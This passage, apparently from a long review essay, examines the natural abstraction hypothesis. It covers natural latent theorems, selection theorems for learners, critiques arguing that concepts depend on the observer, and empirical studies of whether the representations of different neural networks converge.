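Part of the argument can be made exact. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives a sum rule that holds for any distribution:

I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

The left side is the total stochastic redundancy error. On the right, I(Λ;X1,X2) is the information the latent contains about the observables, and the last term is the mediation error. For a full record of the left shoe, the total is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 bit, which is the scuff. For the size alone, it is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. So if a latent explains the whole correlation, dropping a bit of information about the observables while still explaining the correlation reduces the redundancy error by one bit. Pressure to explain and compress is therefore enough to reduce this error, without separate pressure for robustness.

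The sum rule in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* supports a similar conclusion for a learner that tries to predict every observable well with a latent of limited entropy. But both results describe the best available latent, and real training might stop far from it. If Bob's network explains the correlation but keeps 1,000 bits more than it needs, its redundancy errors add up to 1,000 bits, and the sum rule doesn't restrict what those bits contain.

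The robustness argument also has a gap. If Bob must give the same answer whichever shoe he sees, he can report only a redund. But a constant is a redund too, and it is the most robust answer, so he needs some further reason to report as much information as he can.

### A theorem about learners

Turning this argument into a selection theorem would require specifying the learner's tasks, how well it performs them, what counts as its internal representation and what keeps that representation small. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves several selection theorems and takes its general approach from Wentworth.

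In the most relevant part, an agent has a history h of past observations and actions, which it can use only through its memory, a function M(h). In each test, the agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance.

For example, a robot stands at a door that looks the same on two floors of a building. Pushing the door opens it 90% of the time on one floor and 10% of the time on the other. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the floors has to bet the same way on both. If it always bets that the door will open, it wins only 10% of the time on the second of these floors, where betting the other way would win 90%. Its average regret, as a fraction of the best possible win rate, is 0.44, and choosing its bets at random doesn't reduce this.

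In general, suppose the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after another. If the agent's memory merges such histories in a fraction q of all the paired tests, then

average regret ≥ q × 2γ/(1 + 2γ)

For the robot, γ is 0.4. If its average regret is 0.01, it can merge the floors in at most about 2% of tests.

Here, good performance does constrain the agent's internals, but the theorem excludes only memories that contain too little. An agent that remembers its entire history merges nothing, so it passes, just as Bob does with his record of the left shoe.

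Nayebi also proves, under stronger assumptions, that two agents' memories converge, in the sense that each is a function of the other. Both agents' regret on the same tests must approach zero, and the tests must cover every relevant difference between histories. The memories must also be minimal, meaning that they separate two histories only where the tests require different confident bets. The proof assumes this minimality, which the bandwidth argument was supposed to explain.

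The shared memory also depends on the tests. An agent that sees the left shoe and bets only on the right one needs to remember just the size. If some bets concern the left shoe's scuff, two minimal agents will both remember the scuff too, although it isn't part of any natural latent between the shoes. Nayebi accepts this and stresses that different families of tasks select for different internal structure.

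Skill at betting also doesn't guarantee shared predictions. An agent that gives an event a probability of 60% and one that gives it 90% will place the same bet. More finely graded bets reveal an agent's probabilities by making it choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with *K* different known odds. With zero regret and *K* = 10, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. Two agents that do well on such bets must therefore roughly agree about the tested events.

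### Which variables count as the latent

Theorem 1 requires Bob's latent to mediate according to Bob's own model. This is easy to check when Bob is modeling a box of coins, but a brain or a trained network has no variables labeled "latent". Its activations are responses to inputs, and many networks don't assign probabilities to their inputs.

The simplest case is a network that reads X1 and predicts X2. Any layer that carries all the information, such as the last layer of a next-token predictor, is a mediator. But the input is a mediator for the same reason, so finding a mediator in such a network reveals little about the network's concepts.

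Language models are less tidy because most are transformers. In every layer of a transformer, each position in a text can draw on activations at earlier positions, so no single layer lies between the first half of a text and the second. The stored activations from all the layers together do lie between them, but they take up far more space than the text itself.

An image classifier is a different case because it takes both observables as input. Let X1 and X2 be the left and right halves of a photograph. Conditioning on the label "cat" doesn't make the halves independent, since they also share the color of the fur and the light in the room. Conditioning on a variable that depends on both halves can even add dependence, as conditioning on whether the two flips matched did for the coins.

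Researchers usually look for single features, but a feature may fail to mediate even when its whole layer mediates. If Bob's network splits the shoe size into an even-or-odd feature and an above-39 feature, each feature alone leaves one bit of the correlation unexplained. Given either feature alone, Theorem 1 allows one bit of uncertainty about the size, and the actual uncertainty is exactly one bit.

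Wentworth is cautious about this step. In a comment on the 2025 paper, he wrote that anyone trying to apply it directly to large language models is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and intelligence.

### A dictionary with 2¹⁰⁰ entries

Suppose Alice's natural latent has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely values. Bob uses the same latent, but an arbitrary permutation has shuffled his labels for the values. The conditional entropy H(ΛA|ΛB) is zero, so the translation is perfect in the sense of the theorems. But in practice, someone who sees only the labels can't translate them. They would need a dictionary with about 10³⁰ entries, and no shorter rule can replace it. A translator who has seen a billion matching pairs can translate those values but can do little better than guess at the rest.

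Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains after unlimited computation. Relabeling a latent's values therefore doesn't change its errors, however scrambled the new labels are.

Chan and colleagues made this objection in 2023 using a one-way permutation, a relabeling that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. They argued that people who say two minds have the same abstraction mean that it is recognizably the same and fairly easy to translate. Information theory alone may not be able to express this claim. They pointed to versions of information theory that account for limited computation. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had mainly been working on this problem for the past month. The 2025 paper still uses ordinary entropies.

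The example is less damaging if Bob's computation is limited too, because he has to make predictions from his own labels. With an arbitrary permutation, he would need a table as large as Alice's dictionary, and with a one-way permutation, he couldn't recover the information he needs. The example would still work with a secret-key cipher, which Bob could decode easily and Alice couldn't. But ordinary training gives a network no obvious reason to encrypt its concepts.

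Alice may also be able to translate without a dictionary if she can run Bob's model. She can have it generate an example of X1 from one of his labels and then apply her own function f1 to the example, as in the proof of Theorem 1. This works however scrambled the labels are, but it requires access to Bob's internal variables and an efficient way to generate examples from them, which some neural networks provide and human brains do not. The method also works if Bob's latent is a copy of the raw data, so a successful translation doesn't show that he has organized his model around Alice's concept.

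None of this covers how Bob learned his latent. A later reviewer of Chan and colleagues' post thought that natural abstractions research should engage more with learning theory, because the claim that all minds learn the same abstractions is a claim about learning. Learning theory studies what a learner can acquire and how much data and computation it needs.

### What words refer to

Even if minds converge on natural latents, human words might refer to something else. Wentworth and Lorell leave the "hard work" of matching words with latents to the speakers.

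A word can be translatable without denoting a natural latent, because Bob's latent determines every redund. "Large", for shoes above size 39, is such a word. If the observables are the two halves of a photograph of a bicycle, "red" is another when the color shows in both halves, but "stolen" is not, because neither half shows whether the bicycle was stolen. A police report and the seller's behavior might each reveal the theft, but the observables would then be the report and the behavior instead of the photograph's halves. Calculating an error for any word requires first identifying its observables.

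Philosophers have a related dispute about natural kinds, categories that reflect real structure in the world instead of human convention. Some doubt that artifacts can be natural kinds. Chan and colleagues think the natural abstraction hypothesis should include artifacts, since cars are probably natural abstractions in the same way trees are. The theorems can't settle this, because they don't cover what any particular word means.

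### What has changed since the 2023 critique

Besides the encoding problem, Chan and colleagues raised several objections to the research as it stood in 2023. One was that the definitions of natural abstractions depend on how we divide a system into variables. The translation theorems make this dependence explicit by assuming that both agents use the same division.

Natural latents answer the objection about infinite limits better than they answer the others. The Telephone theorem describes what information survives in the limit of an infinitely long chain, but most useful concepts matter only over a limited range. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed with the objection, and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. Theorem 1 now covers any two finite observables, at any distance,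 with an explicit bound on the error.

Chan and colleagues also listed claims that no theorem supported: that natural abstractions are discrete, that their summaries are small, and that selection pressure leads minds to use them. Wentworth had once called the claim about small summaries "basically proven", but he conceded that he had been overexcited. His experience in physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as if they implied small summaries, which may not be true in general.

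Natural latents have closed only part of this gap. For a fixed pair of observables, any two exact natural latents determine each other, so there is no continuum of rivals. But changing the observables slightly may also change the latent slightly, and the theorem doesn't show that the resulting latents fall into distinct concepts. It also doesn't guarantee that summaries are small. For example, two identical strings of a million random bits have a natural latent of a million bits. Nayebi's convergence result is an advance on selection, but it assumes minimal memories and covers only what the tests reward.

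The two sides disagreed more about method. Chan and colleagues wanted precise statements and full proofs, partly because a single counterexample can refute a precise claim. Wentworth answered that adding formal detail makes little sense before finding the right framework, and that academic incentives favor work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly. Later events favor the critics. The 2025 resampling lemma was precise enough for Gillen and Harwood to refute it, and the conjecture that depended on it was precise enough for a computer to check the eventual proof.

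Their last objection was the lack of experiments. Wentworth had called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim and said several times during 2021 that he expected to test it soon, but almost two years after he announced the project there had been no major experiment. He replied that he had run some simple checks on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments to find the right answers and wasn't yet trying to produce impressive evidence for other people. For the details he hadn't settled, it was also hardest to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing.

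One of the three critics later wrote that he stood by the objections and regretted only that the post hadn't made clear how "wildly more optimistic" Wentworth's writing was than his own view. The 2025 paper supplies much of the formal work the critics had asked for but contains no experiments on minds or trained networks.

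## Whether concepts depend on the observer

People might share concepts because they have similar eyes, brains and needs, rather than because the world favors those concepts. A mind without these similarities could then predict the same world using quite different concepts. Harwood defends this view in *Abstractions are not Natural*. He argues that a difference between two minds' concepts would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis only if the minds shared senses, environment, constraints and goals.

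### Harwood's four conditions

Suppose two systems with the same goals explore the same place, one through a color camera and the other through a black-and-white one. The second never forms the concept "blue". Harwood expects defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis to attribute this difference to the camera, so the hypothesis can apply only to systems with similar senses. The systems also need similar environments, or an islander who has never seen a laptop, and so has no concept of one, would be a counterexample. They need similar constraints as well. A tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history would not form the concept "Bulgaria", because it lacks the brain for it.

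A simple game illustrates both constraints and goals. The board has 6 × 6 cells, each black or white. A player moves a cursor one cell at a time and can flip the color of the cell under it. At the end, player A gets a point for every black cell in the top half and every white cell in the bottom half. A program could list what to do for each cell in each color, which makes 72 cases. A program that has to be short instead sorts the cells into "top half" and "bottom half" and needs only four rules.

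Player B has the same view of the board and the same limit on program length, but gets a point for every white cell on the outer rim and every black cell in the 4 × 4 square inside it. Harwood expects B to form the concepts "rim" and "middle square" instead. These have nothing in common with A's concepts. Each half of the board has 18 cells, 8 of them in the middle square, so knowing which half a cell is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim.

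Honeybees have a dance that means nectar is about 40 meters away. People don't form this concept by themselves, but a defender of the hypothesis could say they can easily learn it. Harwood replies that scientists needed years of study to learn it, and that they succeeded because they wanted to understand bees. He thinks adding all four conditions brings the hypothesis close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

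In a related argument, *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) predicts that two systems, whether brains or neural networks, share representations to the extent that their senses, bodies, goals and surroundings impose similar demands. An organism's Umwelt is the part of the world it can sense, understand and act on. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. Differences between species are systematic. For example, mantis shrimp have sixteen types of light receptor where humans have three, and some migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. If all capable systems were instead approaching one best picture of the world, their remaining differences should look like random errors.

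This is good evidence against the idea that all minds converge on a single picture, but the natural abstraction hypothesis in its current form also predicts that minds use different subsets of the available concepts. Bosch and colleagues accept that a few basic features may be universal, since sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all detect a solid obstacle. They disagree more sharply with Wentworth about what happens as minds become more capable. They doubt that a bee with more brain capacity and data would acquire human representations, while Wentworth expects capable minds to overcome the limits of their senses, as people did with infrared light. Magnetic fields also fit his view, because physicists understand them but cannot feel them.

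### The replies, applied to the game

Wentworth's reply that narrow agents use different subsets of a common stock of concepts applies easily to the two players. They are about as narrow as agents can be, so the game isn't a hard test. They also share more than the names of their regions suggest, because both need to know the cursor's row, although B's regions depend on the column as well. A player that didn't yet know which of the two goals it would have could track the cursor's row and column and work out either pair of regions later.

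His other argument was about efficiency, and in the game four rules do replace 72 cases. But B's program also needs only four rules, so efficiency explains why both players group the cells but not why they would group them in the same way.

A commenter on Harwood's post then put both players on the same board. The players want different colors in 18 of the 36 cells, so each keeps undoing some of the other's work. When B whitens the rim, A blackens the ten rim cells in the top half again but leaves the ten in the bottom half alone. B therefore benefits from learning "top half", although its score doesn't depend on that concept. This example refutes Harwood's claim that systems need similar goals to converge.

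It also makes each player part of the other's environment. The cells start with random, independent colors, so without players the only natural latent for either pair of regions is a constant. Suppose an observer sees finished boards, each from a game that either A or B played alone, with equal probability. The left and right halves of the board then have an exact natural latent, the identity of the player, which carries 1 bit. This latent exists only because the players have goals. The two goals require different colors in nine cells of each half, and any one of those cells identifies the player.

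The commenter accepts that the answer depends on whether we count the players as part of nature. On this view, the bees' dance is natural for anyone who needs to predict bees. Distance is natural too, but the meter isn't, because other cultures measured in yards or cubits.

Another commenter objected to the condition about senses. Some deafblind people understand speech by touching the speaker's face, a method called Tadoma, and they can use the same concepts as everyone else. They are a good example of people with very different senses reaching the same concepts, though they also have human brains and human teachers.

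### Whether the hypothesis can still fail

Harwood found it confusing that people readily agreed that many systems have different concepts but didn't count this against the hypothesis. He has a point, because no list of missing concepts can refute it. A defender can always say that a system didn't need a concept or couldn't form it. But the hypothesis could still fail Wentworth's own test, which is whether capable, general-purpose systems converge on the same concepts despite having different goals.

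Learning speed is a test that doesn't depend on which concepts a system already uses. There are about nine billion ways to choose 18 of the board's 36 cells, and a learner with no preference among them would have to see the labels of nearly all the cells to be sure of the right one. If B learned "top half" from a handful of labeled cells, the concept would be readily available to B even though B had never needed it. If B needed as many labels as for a random set of 18 cells, "top half" would not be natural for B in any useful sense.

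Harwood also reports Alex Altair's suggestion for making the claim measurable. Small changes in a system's goals should change its concepts only a little, and a large change in concepts should require exponentially different goals. The patterns that A and B want differ in half the cells, as two random patterns would on average, so their different concepts are consistent with this proposal. A better test would compare players whose goals differ in only one or two cells. Harwood knew of no work that had measured similarity between goals or between concepts.

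He also proposed trying to prove that agents succeed at their goals only if they use a particular set of abstractions. Nayebi's later theorems are a step in this direction, but the memory they guarantee still depends on the tasks.

### One molecule in a gas

An earlier post, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024), records a conversation with Wentworth that begins with the pressure of a gas. Soto suggests that pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared only about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for it.

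Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary of present measurements for predicting that molecule's position much later. Collisions amplify every measurement error until no other information is useful. For example, if each collision made an error ten times larger, an observer with instruments a trillion times more precise could follow the molecules for only twelve more collisions. In ordinary air, a molecule collides billions of times per second, so the advantage would disappear almost immediately.

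Soto objected that the pressure gives no information about where in the box the molecule is, so tracking it wouldn't help either. Wentworth answered that observers can't choose freely what to track. Their instruments determine which states they can tell apart, and with instruments of limited precision, the usual three quantities summarize nearly everything relevant to the later state. Observers can only choose to discard more information. Soto concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that natural abstractions depend on the observer, because an observer with different senses can distinguish different states and may end up with a different summary.

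He also defended convergence by arguing that some agents learn their immediate goals only late, like a player who discovers halfway through a game how to win it. Until then, they do best to gather resources and information that will be useful whatever the goal is. This rewards general intelligence, and Wentworth claims that a generally intelligent agent can pick up almost any natural abstraction when it needs to. Soto found it reasonable to expect such agents to end up with similar concepts, but thought the important question was how similar those concepts would be.

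This argument depends on which goals are likely. If all 2³⁶ color patterns of the board were equally likely to be the player's goal, no grouping of the cells would be more useful in advance than any other with the same group sizes, so the player would have to track each cell separately. Rows and columns are a better basis only if goals tend to involve connected regions. Soto made a similar objection to a reader who suggested that natural summaries are those with an unusually wide influence on the world. He argued that one can construct as many quantities affected by one summary as by any other, so we first need to decide which quantities matter.

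One of Harwood's commenters answered that if the world has a few levers that control much of what happens in the long term, agents with very different long-term goals will all want to understand them. But this claim about our world would need evidence, and no theorem about natural latents implies it.

### The same photographs, divided two ways

Observers may also divide the same data differently, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorems require them to share X1 and X2. In the shoe example, a different division left only a constant as the natural latent. Changing the division can also produce an equally informative but entirely different natural latent.

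Suppose Alice and Bob have four photographs, showing one house on each of two streets on Monday and on Tuesday. Each photograph shows whether the house is red or green and whether the weather is sunny or rainy. A house keeps its color, and both streets have the same weather. The two house colors and the two days' weather are independent, and each is a fair coin flip. There are three ways to divide the photographs into two pairs:

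| X1 and X2 | Exact natural latent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| first street; second street | the weather on both days | 2 bits |
| Monday; Tuesday | the colors of both houses | 2 bits |
| first street on Monday and second on Tuesday; the other two photographs | all the colors and weather | 4 bits |

In the first division, both parts record Monday's and Tuesday's weather, and nothing else connects them. In the second, each part records a different day's weather, but both show the same two houses. In the third, each part contains one photograph of each house, taken on different days, so each part shows both houses and both days' weather.

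If Alice divides the photographs by street and Bob by day, each has an exact natural latent, but knowing Bob's gives no information about the 2 bits in Alice's. Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because the house colors don't make the two streets independent. If the data are four photographs of a real town, neither division is a mistake. Dividing by day picks out lasting objects, and dividing by street picks out conditions that spread over an area.

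Physics limits the choice of observables somewhat, since it gives us reason to choose ones that are separate in space or time. But here one agent separates them in space and the other in time, and both choices are reasonable.

The problem disappears if Bob's latent must meet a stronger condition, making all four photographs independent of one another. Such a latent also makes any two groups of photographs independent, so by Theorem 1 it determines both the weather and the house colors. Condensation would keep these as four separate latents, each with its own scope. Alice and Bob would still have to agree on what counts as a single photograph.

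Harwood's two cameras cause a milder difference. Suppose Bob's camera can't distinguish red houses from green ones. If both agents divide the photographs by street, they both find the weather. If they divide them by day, Alice finds the house colors and Bob finds only a constant. In each case, Bob's concepts are a subset of Alice's. The two ways of dividing the photographs give concepts with nothing in common, which is a much bigger problem for a hypothesis about a common stock of concepts.

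### How objective the gas is

In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) calls his approach to gases "territory-first" because it derives an abstraction from the physical system, with little reference to any particular mind. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all find that only a gas's energy, volume and number of molecules help predict its distant future. A February 2026 essay on the limits of universality argues that even this favorable case depends on an observer's choices.

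Its first example is entropy, which in statistical mechanics measures how many detailed states are compatible with a large-scale description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists have to group the detailed states into cells before they can count them, and the physics doesn't determine the size of the cells. Entropy does therefore depend on a choice, but Wentworth's argument doesn't use entropy. The energy of the gas is the same for any choice of cells. Even differences in entropy between large-scale states stay the same, because halving the width of the cells in every direction adds six bits per molecule to the entropy of each state.

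The choice of large-scale variables matters more. Suppose the box contains two kinds of molecules and only one observer has instruments that can tell them apart. That observer can track the number of each kind, which stays constant if the molecules don't react, while the other tracks only the total. Their descriptions differ, but the total is a function of the two separate numbers. As with the cameras, one observer's concepts are a subset of the other's.

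The essay also points out that the laws governing the molecules work equally well forward and backward in time. To explain why entropy increases toward the future, physicists also assume that the universe began with very low entropy. So the gas's behavior depends partly on how the universe began, whereas Wentworth's wording suggests it is a property of the gas alone. But all observers share the same early universe, so this dependence gives them no reason to form different concepts.

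Another objection is that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but light also has a temperature and contains no molecules. This is an advantage for natural latents. In a hot oven at equilibrium, let X1 be the state of the air and X2 the state of the radiation. The same temperature can be calculated from X1 alone or, with a different function, from X2 alone, as redundancy requires.

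The essay is more convincing about generalizing from gases to everything else. Physics uses different theories at different scales, and the transitions between them often aren't smooth. For example, as the wavelength of light shrinks, bright patterns appear where rays converge, and physicists need ideas from both wave optics and ray optics to understand them. A mind that works mainly at one scale may therefore lack the concepts that suit another. The essay argues that more data wouldn't remove every difference, because people chose what the instruments measure and which results to keep.

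Few everyday things have a short list of conserved quantities, as a sealed box of gas does. Wentworth himself considers the territory-first theory incomplete. Natural latents specify which information should pass between parts of a system, but they specify much less about how to represent that information or which laws connect the high-level variables.

### Yudkowsky on predictive and reflective concepts

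A reader of Wentworth's 2025 update proposed an exception for concepts that depend on the mind that has them, such as love or humor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, had already drawn a similar distinction. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI come from Yudkowsky's rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis. He gave Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right on this point.

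Yudkowsky's answer in the comments was less sweeping. He expects some overlap between human and AI concepts that purely predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects less overlap for concepts about what one can do with things, and much less for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example is "easy to understand", since an AI system might have nothing like effort and might instead classify problems by which of its methods work on them. But he thinks this concept may be general enough for a match to exist after all. A reply in the same discussion lists "appealing" as another reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones.

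This matters because Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective. One commenter pointed out that people value their own happiness and some control over their own futures. By contrast, the goal of a robot that only minimizes the amount of blue in the world hardly refers to the robot.

The translation theorems can apply to reflective concepts. Let X1 be how quickly one large group of people understands each of a set of texts, and X2 the same for another group. If the texts' difficulty for people is nearly a redund, any model that explains the correlation between the groups nearly determines that difficulty. For a similar reason, another commenter on Wentworth's post expects AI systems that predict human behavior to represent human values fairly explicitly, much as B learns "top half" to predict A.

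But B can learn A's regions without wanting the top half to be black. An AI system could likewise know exactly which texts people find easy and never sort its own problems that way. When someone asked whether two people would have the same trouble with each other's reflective concepts, those who replied said it was a matter of degree, because human brains share nearly the same architecture. For these concepts, Harwood's explanation of why people agree is probably right.

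## Measurements of agreement between trained networks

Trained networks are easier to compare than people or bees, because researchers can read every number a network computes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) write that "different modern neural nets largely converge on common internal representations". They cite the success of grafting and merging networks, along with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). Other researchers have since repeated Huh and colleagues' measurements with better baselines and far more data, and their results support only part of the original conclusion.

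### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. Its name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the world outside, much as networks receive only photographs, captions and other data.

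To test this, Huh and colleagues checked whether two networks agree about which items are similar. Suppose a collection of captioned photographs includes one of a red sports car. An image model places it closest to photographs of a red bus and a blue sports car. A language model, which sees only the captions, places its caption closest to those of the blue sports car and a racing driver. The two models share one neighbor out of two, so this item scores 0.5. In general, if S and S' are the sets of an item's k nearest neighbors in the two models, then

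score = average over all items of |S ∩ S'| / k

Two identical models score 1. The measure compares only lists of neighbors, so it works even if one model uses more numbers per item than the other.

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with k = 10. They compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with image models of various sizes, and kept the highest score over all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better also agreed better with the image models. The scores reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten, though chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain. The CLIP models agreed best with the language models, but they learn from images and captions together,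 so their agreement isn't independent.

They also compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that could solve more of 19 visual tasks agreed more closely with one another. Many of the 78 had learned from unusual data, including artificial images. These models are likely to be both less capable and less like the others, so the effect of ability is hard to separate from that of training data.

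Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation if there is one, and training favors simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealized world, which consists of a sequence of discrete events. A contrastive learner there learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. If the world is smooth enough, its ideal representation f satisfies

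f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a,b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ] + constant

where P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, these probabilities are the same for photographs as for captions. An image learner and a language learner therefore end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant. Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and one caption can fit many photographs. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover this case. They suggest that the information the two kinds of data share sets an upper limit on agreement, and in a preliminary test, more detailed captions did raise the scores.

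### Scores that rise with network size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can make networks look alike. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the similarities two models assign to every pair of items in the collection. It should be near zero for unrelated models, but for two unrelated sets of random numbers, with n items and d numbers per item, it is about d/(n + d), or 0.5 when n and d are both 1,024. The numbers in real networks are less random, so the effect is smaller, but it still raises scores for models with longer representations. Deeper models also tend to score higher when the best score across layers is reported, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

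To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they took the score that only 5% of them exceeded as the new zero, and left a perfect score at 1. They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models from the original study, and calculated how closely agreement tracked the language model's ability:

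| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The neighbor score hardly changes because its chance level is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on the size of the model. Gröger and colleagues also found that the models don't agree on how far away the neighbors are. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which items are near each other. Their tests on video models showed the same pattern, though the trend was clear only in the larger ones.

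### From a thousand photographs to fifteen million

In a collection of 1,024 items, ten neighbors are the nearest 1%. Many of them may be only vaguely similar to the item, because the collection has nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 items but looked for their neighbors in much larger collections. For the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, they obtained these scores:

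| Size of collection | k = 1 | k = 10 | Chance at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

Two image models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of one million and 15 million. Scores between image and language models held steady when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size.

An invented example shows how agreement can be perfect at one scale and absent at another. Suppose a collection has 100 categories of ten items each. Both models place members of the same category close together, but they arrange the members by unrelated details. With k = 9, every item's nearest neighbors are the other members of its category, so the score is 1. If each category grows to 1,000 items, an item's nine nearest neighbors in each model come from 999 candidates, and the score falls to about 9/999, or 0.009.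 Raising k to 999 restores it to 1, even though the models share only the categories in all three cases.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies to Koepke and colleagues that, with k fixed, a larger collection brings the neighbors closer to each item, so the collapse in scores is at least partly an effect of scale. The scores are also about 12,000 times chance in the larger collection, compared with 14 times in the small one. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a score of 1% cannot be evidence of full convergence, however far it is above chance. Both claims can be right, because networks can share some structure without having identical representations.

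Their objection also applies to the Aristotelian hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues measured "local" agreement with ten neighbors out of about a thousand, which Koepke and colleagues consider coarse.

They also checked whether language models have continued to move toward image models as they improved. With a collection of a million items and k = 10, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2, though the trend returned when k covered the nearest 1%. In the original set-up, they tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the 2024 study. When they measured ability by text prediction, the old trend partly continued. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge instead, agreement leveled off, and the old trend line predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than the average of those scores did. These comparisons held the image model fixed, so they don't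 show what happens when both kinds of model improve together.

Missing detail in captions might explain the gap between image and language models. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories. They measured the distances between all pairs of items in each model, then correlated those distances between models. Longer, more detailed captions raised the correlation, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that length, the correlation between image and language models was only 51–58% of the correlation between good image models. Six language models, by contrast, ordered the items within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. So image and language models seem to organize similar information in different ways, which the translation theorems allow.

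### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

The Aristotelian hypothesis rests on a comparison between a measure based on near neighbors and measures that use distances across the whole collection. These differ both in how much of the collection they cover and in whether they compare distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences by adding a measure that covers the whole collection but does not compare distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, and counts the links that two models' trees share.

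After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than shuffling could explain, and larger models generally shared more. The new score closely tracked the neighbor score, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends to the global structure. But the two scores are partly correlated by construction, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbor, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbors.

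They next reduced the credit for each shared neighbor or link if the models disagreed about its length. Under a mild rule, a 10% disagreement removed 9% of the credit, and 86% of the neighbor score and 83% of the tree score remained. Under a stricter rule, the same disagreement removed 61%, and 39% and 35% of the scores remained. When it removed nearly all the credit, about 6% of each score remained. Any stricter rule lowers the scores, so it is more informative that the advantage of larger models shrank too. The models therefore agree more robustly on which items are similar than on how similar they are, at least in a collection of 1,024 items. You et al. didn't repeat the test with millions of items.

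### Similar geometry and shared information

None of these scores measures conditional entropy, the quantity in the translation theorems. Suppose two networks each give 1,024 photographs 1,024 different representations. Either network's representation of a photograph is then enough to identify the photograph, and so to look up the other network's representation of it. Within this collection, the conditional entropy is zero in both directions. It would still be zero if one network had assigned its representations at random, but the neighbor score would then be no better than chance.

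Conversely, the score can stay the same when one model records information that the other lacks. Suppose an image model also records ten independent yes-or-no details that captions never mention, and each one moves a photograph's representation only slightly. The photograph's neighbors stay the same, so the score does too, but those ten bits can't be recovered from the captions.

Networks could also develop similar geometry for reasons other than natural abstractions. Most of the networks in these studies are transformers, and many learned from overlapping parts of the internet. Language models learn from human-written text, so they could pick up human categories even if those categories were conventions. Learning from human text explains less of the agreement with DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, although people chose what to photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that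 researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could also make networks converge.

Measured agreement also depends on the test items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the trained model and its input data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain all the agreement. For example, any two competent models would sort a collection of only cats and ships alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more fundamental objection that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two networks represent the same thing, and recommends looking at how a network uses a representation in a task.

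### Translation without paired examples

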